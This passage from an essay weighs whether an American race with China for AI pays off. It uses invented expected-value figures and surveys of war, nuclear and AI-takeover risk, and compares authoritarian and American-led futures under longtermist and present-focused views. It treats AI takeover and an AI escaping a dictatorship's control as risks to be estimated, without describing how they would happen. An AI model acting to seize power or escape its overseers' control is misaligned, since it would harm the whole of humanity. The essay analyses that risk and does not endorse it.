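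A higher chance of AI takeover also reduces the gain from preventing authoritarian rule, because a dictatorship that loses control of its AI won't last. If AI has an 80 percent chance of taking over no matter which country leads, authoritarian rule matters only in the remaining 20 percent of cases. The gain from racing then falls from 0.025 to 0.005, which is less than the expected harm. People who share Yudkowsky's fears therefore have little reason to care which country wins.

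The figures for takeover and authoritarian rule both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful. If it doesn't, racing does little to prevent authoritarian rule and adds little risk of takeover. Leaders might still go to war because they wrongly expect AI to be decisive. If *q* is the probability that AI becomes that powerful, and the loss from war stays at 0.002 either way, the net benefit of racing is 0.015*q* − 0.002, which is positive only when *q* is more than about 13 percent.

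### Published estimates of war and AI takeover

Researchers have estimated the chance of war from historical records, surveys and forecasts. Bear Braumoeller's 2019 book gives an estimate based on past wars, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

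To estimate the risk of AI takeover, researchers have to rely on expert opinion, because there are no past takeovers to count. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026.

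| Event | Estimate | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war before 2050 | About 33% | 80,000 Hours, using 2023 forecasts | One researcher's judgement, based on past wars and forecasts |
| War between the United States and China before 2035 | 15% | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, as of November 2025 | Combined forecast of 575 people |
| War with battle deaths above 1% of world population, within a century | 13% | Mershon Center, on a 2019 book | Statistical model that assumes 50 wars |
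| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% | Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Survey medians |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16% | Kauk, on a 2023 survey | Answers from 1,321 AI researchers |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute, 2024 | Forecasts after structured debate |
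| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Median of an expert panel |

The war estimates differ widely mainly because they are for different events. A great-power war doesn't have to involve the United States and China, and most wars don't kill 10 million people. The Metaculus forecast for a war between the two countries before 2035 has changed little, from 17 percent when 80,000 Hours cited it in June 2023 to 15 percent now. Since fewer years remain, 15 percent implies a slightly higher risk per year.

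*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 447 specialists about the next ten years. More than 40 percent expected a world war, and 70 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 percent two years earlier. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had thought a world war 45 percent likely, the share expecting one might have been zero. The rise in the Taiwan figure still shows that specialists have become more worried.

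The AI estimates conflict. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics', and the middle 90 percent of answers from AI researchers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Prominent individuals are often more worried than the typical researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, cites Yoshua Bengio's figure of 20 percent for a catastrophic outcome and Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

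Track records don't show whether to believe superforecasters or domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Asking AI doesn't help either, because although Kauk got a median answer of 10 percent when he put the survey question to 241 language models, he thinks their answers mostly echo what people have written.

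### From estimates to a verdict

Nearly all these figures are estimates of how likely a danger is, but to weigh a policy we have to estimate how much it would change that likelihood. Suppose racing raises the chance of takeover by a tenth of its current level. Someone who starts from 20 percent should add 2 percentage points, which cancels almost all the gain in the invented example. A sceptic who starts from 0.12 percent should add about a hundredth of a percentage point, which hardly matters. So the two could agree completely about how racing affects safety work and still disagree about whether to race.

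Williams and colleagues did ask experts how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance of an invasion by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk, from 5 to 10 percent. If the 5 percent already accounts for the chance of an invasion, the risk without one is about 3.3 percent. A policy that made an invasion 10 points more likely would then add about 0.7 points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. This estimate is rough because survey medians don't combine exactly, but it gives some idea of how much nuclear risk chip restrictions would add if they made an invasion more likely.

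In the same survey, the median respondent's forecast didn't change on the assumption that missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one way AI could upset the nuclear balance. This is some evidence against the fear that better sensors alone would cause a war, although the scenario was much milder than a superintelligence finding every submarine at once.

One calculation by 80,000 Hours gives a 45 percent chance of a major great-power war by 2100. Its range for the chance that war directly causes serious long-term damage is 0.05 to 2 percent. Dividing that range by 45 percent suggests that each such war would directly destroy about 0.1 to 4 percent of the future's value on average, if serious damage means losing all of it. Even at 4 percent, racing would have to raise the chance of war by more than 60 percentage points to cancel a gain of 2.5 percent of the future's value.

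So a longtermist who accepts these figures can't reject racing on the basis of war's direct damage alone. The case against racing has to depend on what a war would lead to, or on racing making AI takeover more likely. This weakens the claim that the risk of war by itself makes racing self-defeating, but it doesn't justify racing, because the gain of 0.025 is invented and could be much smaller.

### How bad would a future led by Beijing be?

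That gain depends partly on how much worse the future would be under the Chinese Communist Party. With the invented probabilities, racing is worthwhile only if lasting Party rule would reduce the future's value by more than 24 percent (0.012 ÷ 0.05 = 0.24). Longtermists disagree about whether the reduction would be that large.

One argument for a lower figure is that governments repress people largely because they fear losing power. If AI made rebellion impossible, the Party might feel safe enough to tolerate more criticism. People could also be rich, and AI might help planners avoid disasters like the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control just because they felt secure, and freedom to criticise is worth much less if criticism can never change anything.

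The case for a higher figure depends on what humanity would never discover, and it holds even if most people aren't miserable. Ideas about slavery, women's rights and the treatment of animals changed because people could argue against the accepted view and persuade others. The Party rejects independent courts and organised opposition, so its mistakes could last as long as its rule. A society could be comfortable for a million years and still achieve far less than a freer one would have. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage and became a democracy, which suggests that the problem is the political system and not Chinese culture.

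A third view is that some tyrannies would be worse than extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks and his co-authors that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race. In the comparison, accepting that slogan means giving authoritarian rule an *L* above 1. At 1.2, the gain from racing would be 0.06 instead of 0.025. An *L* above 1 would make sense for a future of permanent mass suffering, but it is hard to defend for present-day China, where most people consider their lives worth living.

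How long the rule lasted would matter even more. A dictatorship that fell after a century would take up only 0.01 percent of a million-year future. For a longtermist, the argument therefore depends mostly on the rule being lasting, which in turn depends on the disputed claim that AI would remove every means of ending a tyranny.

A Chinese lead could also change the chance of AI takeover. The Party's fear of rivals might make it quick to shut down an AI it couldn't control. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news. Before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet authorities kept known flaws in the reactor's design from its operators. And because China is now behind, any lead it gained would probably be narrow and leave little time for safety work.

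### Would American rule be better?

Even if rule by Beijing would be very bad, the value of an American lead depends on what America would do with it. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, a citizen of neither country asked whether anyone had justified the assumption that American control would be better. The writer wanted to know what life under each system would be like for a non-citizen, which is the right question for longtermists, who try to count everyone equally. Most people in the world can't vote in American elections, and the American constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection.

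American leaders could also use AI against their own democracy. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The forecast doesn't specify which two or how long authoritarian rule would last, but it suggests that experts expect rapid AI progress to put even established democracies at risk.

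The comparison therefore needs another row for the risk of a lasting American dictatorship. If such a dictatorship would also halve the future's value, and racing raised its probability by 2.6 percentage points, the whole advantage of racing would disappear. Katzke and Futerman's fear of concentrated power would then matter as much as their fear of war.

An American-led future still seems more likely to go well, because the United States has more ways to correct its mistakes. But the advantage is smaller than a comparison of the two countries today suggests, since AI powerful enough to dominate the world would also weaken those safeguards. Longtermists have a much stronger reason to prevent anyone from ruling permanently than to help one country do so.

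### Giving most weight to people alive now

Many people don't accept that future generations matter as much as longtermists think. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why this matters in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now will think the reverse, because the first war already kills nearly all of them.

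For this person, *L* is the share of what living people have to lose that an outcome would take away. *L* would still be 1 for an AI takeover that killed everyone. It would be much less than half for lasting authoritarian rule, because that would affect living people for decades, not a million years, and the 1.4 billion people in China already live under the Party. Suppose *L* is a tenth for authoritarian rule and also a tenth for a great-power war, which is about three times the share of the world's people who died in World War II.

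With the same invented probabilities, the benefit of racing falls to 0.005 while the harm stays at 0.012, so racing now does more harm than good. If racing left the chance of takeover unchanged, 5 extra percentage points of war risk would cancel its benefit, compared with 25 for the longtermist, because war now counts five times as much relative to authoritarian rule.

Even someone who cares only about people alive today may have reason to worry more about AI takeover than about war. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in the 2026 survey attributes to AI about two thirds of the risk of any catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity this century, with the rest coming from all other causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. If progress is slow, AI's share is only about 30 percent. Someone focused on the present should therefore worry mostly about AI if they expect rapid progress,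 but not if they expect slow progress.

The medical benefits of developing AI quickly count for more on this view. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them by improving medicine. A longtermist can treat a few years' delay as a tiny loss, but people who are old or seriously ill might die before better treatments arrive. This is a reason to develop AI quickly, but not a reason to beat China, and a war between the US and China would probably set medicine back.

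People who are unsure which view is right can't average the two results. The longtermist's gain of 0.013 is a share of all the value the future might hold, whereas the present-focused person's loss of 0.007 is a share of what living people have. Converting one into the other requires deciding how much future people matter, which is the question in dispute.

Some policies are worth having however one weighs these risks. One is a secure communications network that would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis, since it would neither shorten America's lead nor speed up AI. When Williams and colleagues asked about such a network, the median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 15 percent. But the experts gave governments only a 15 percent chance of deciding to build it within three years.
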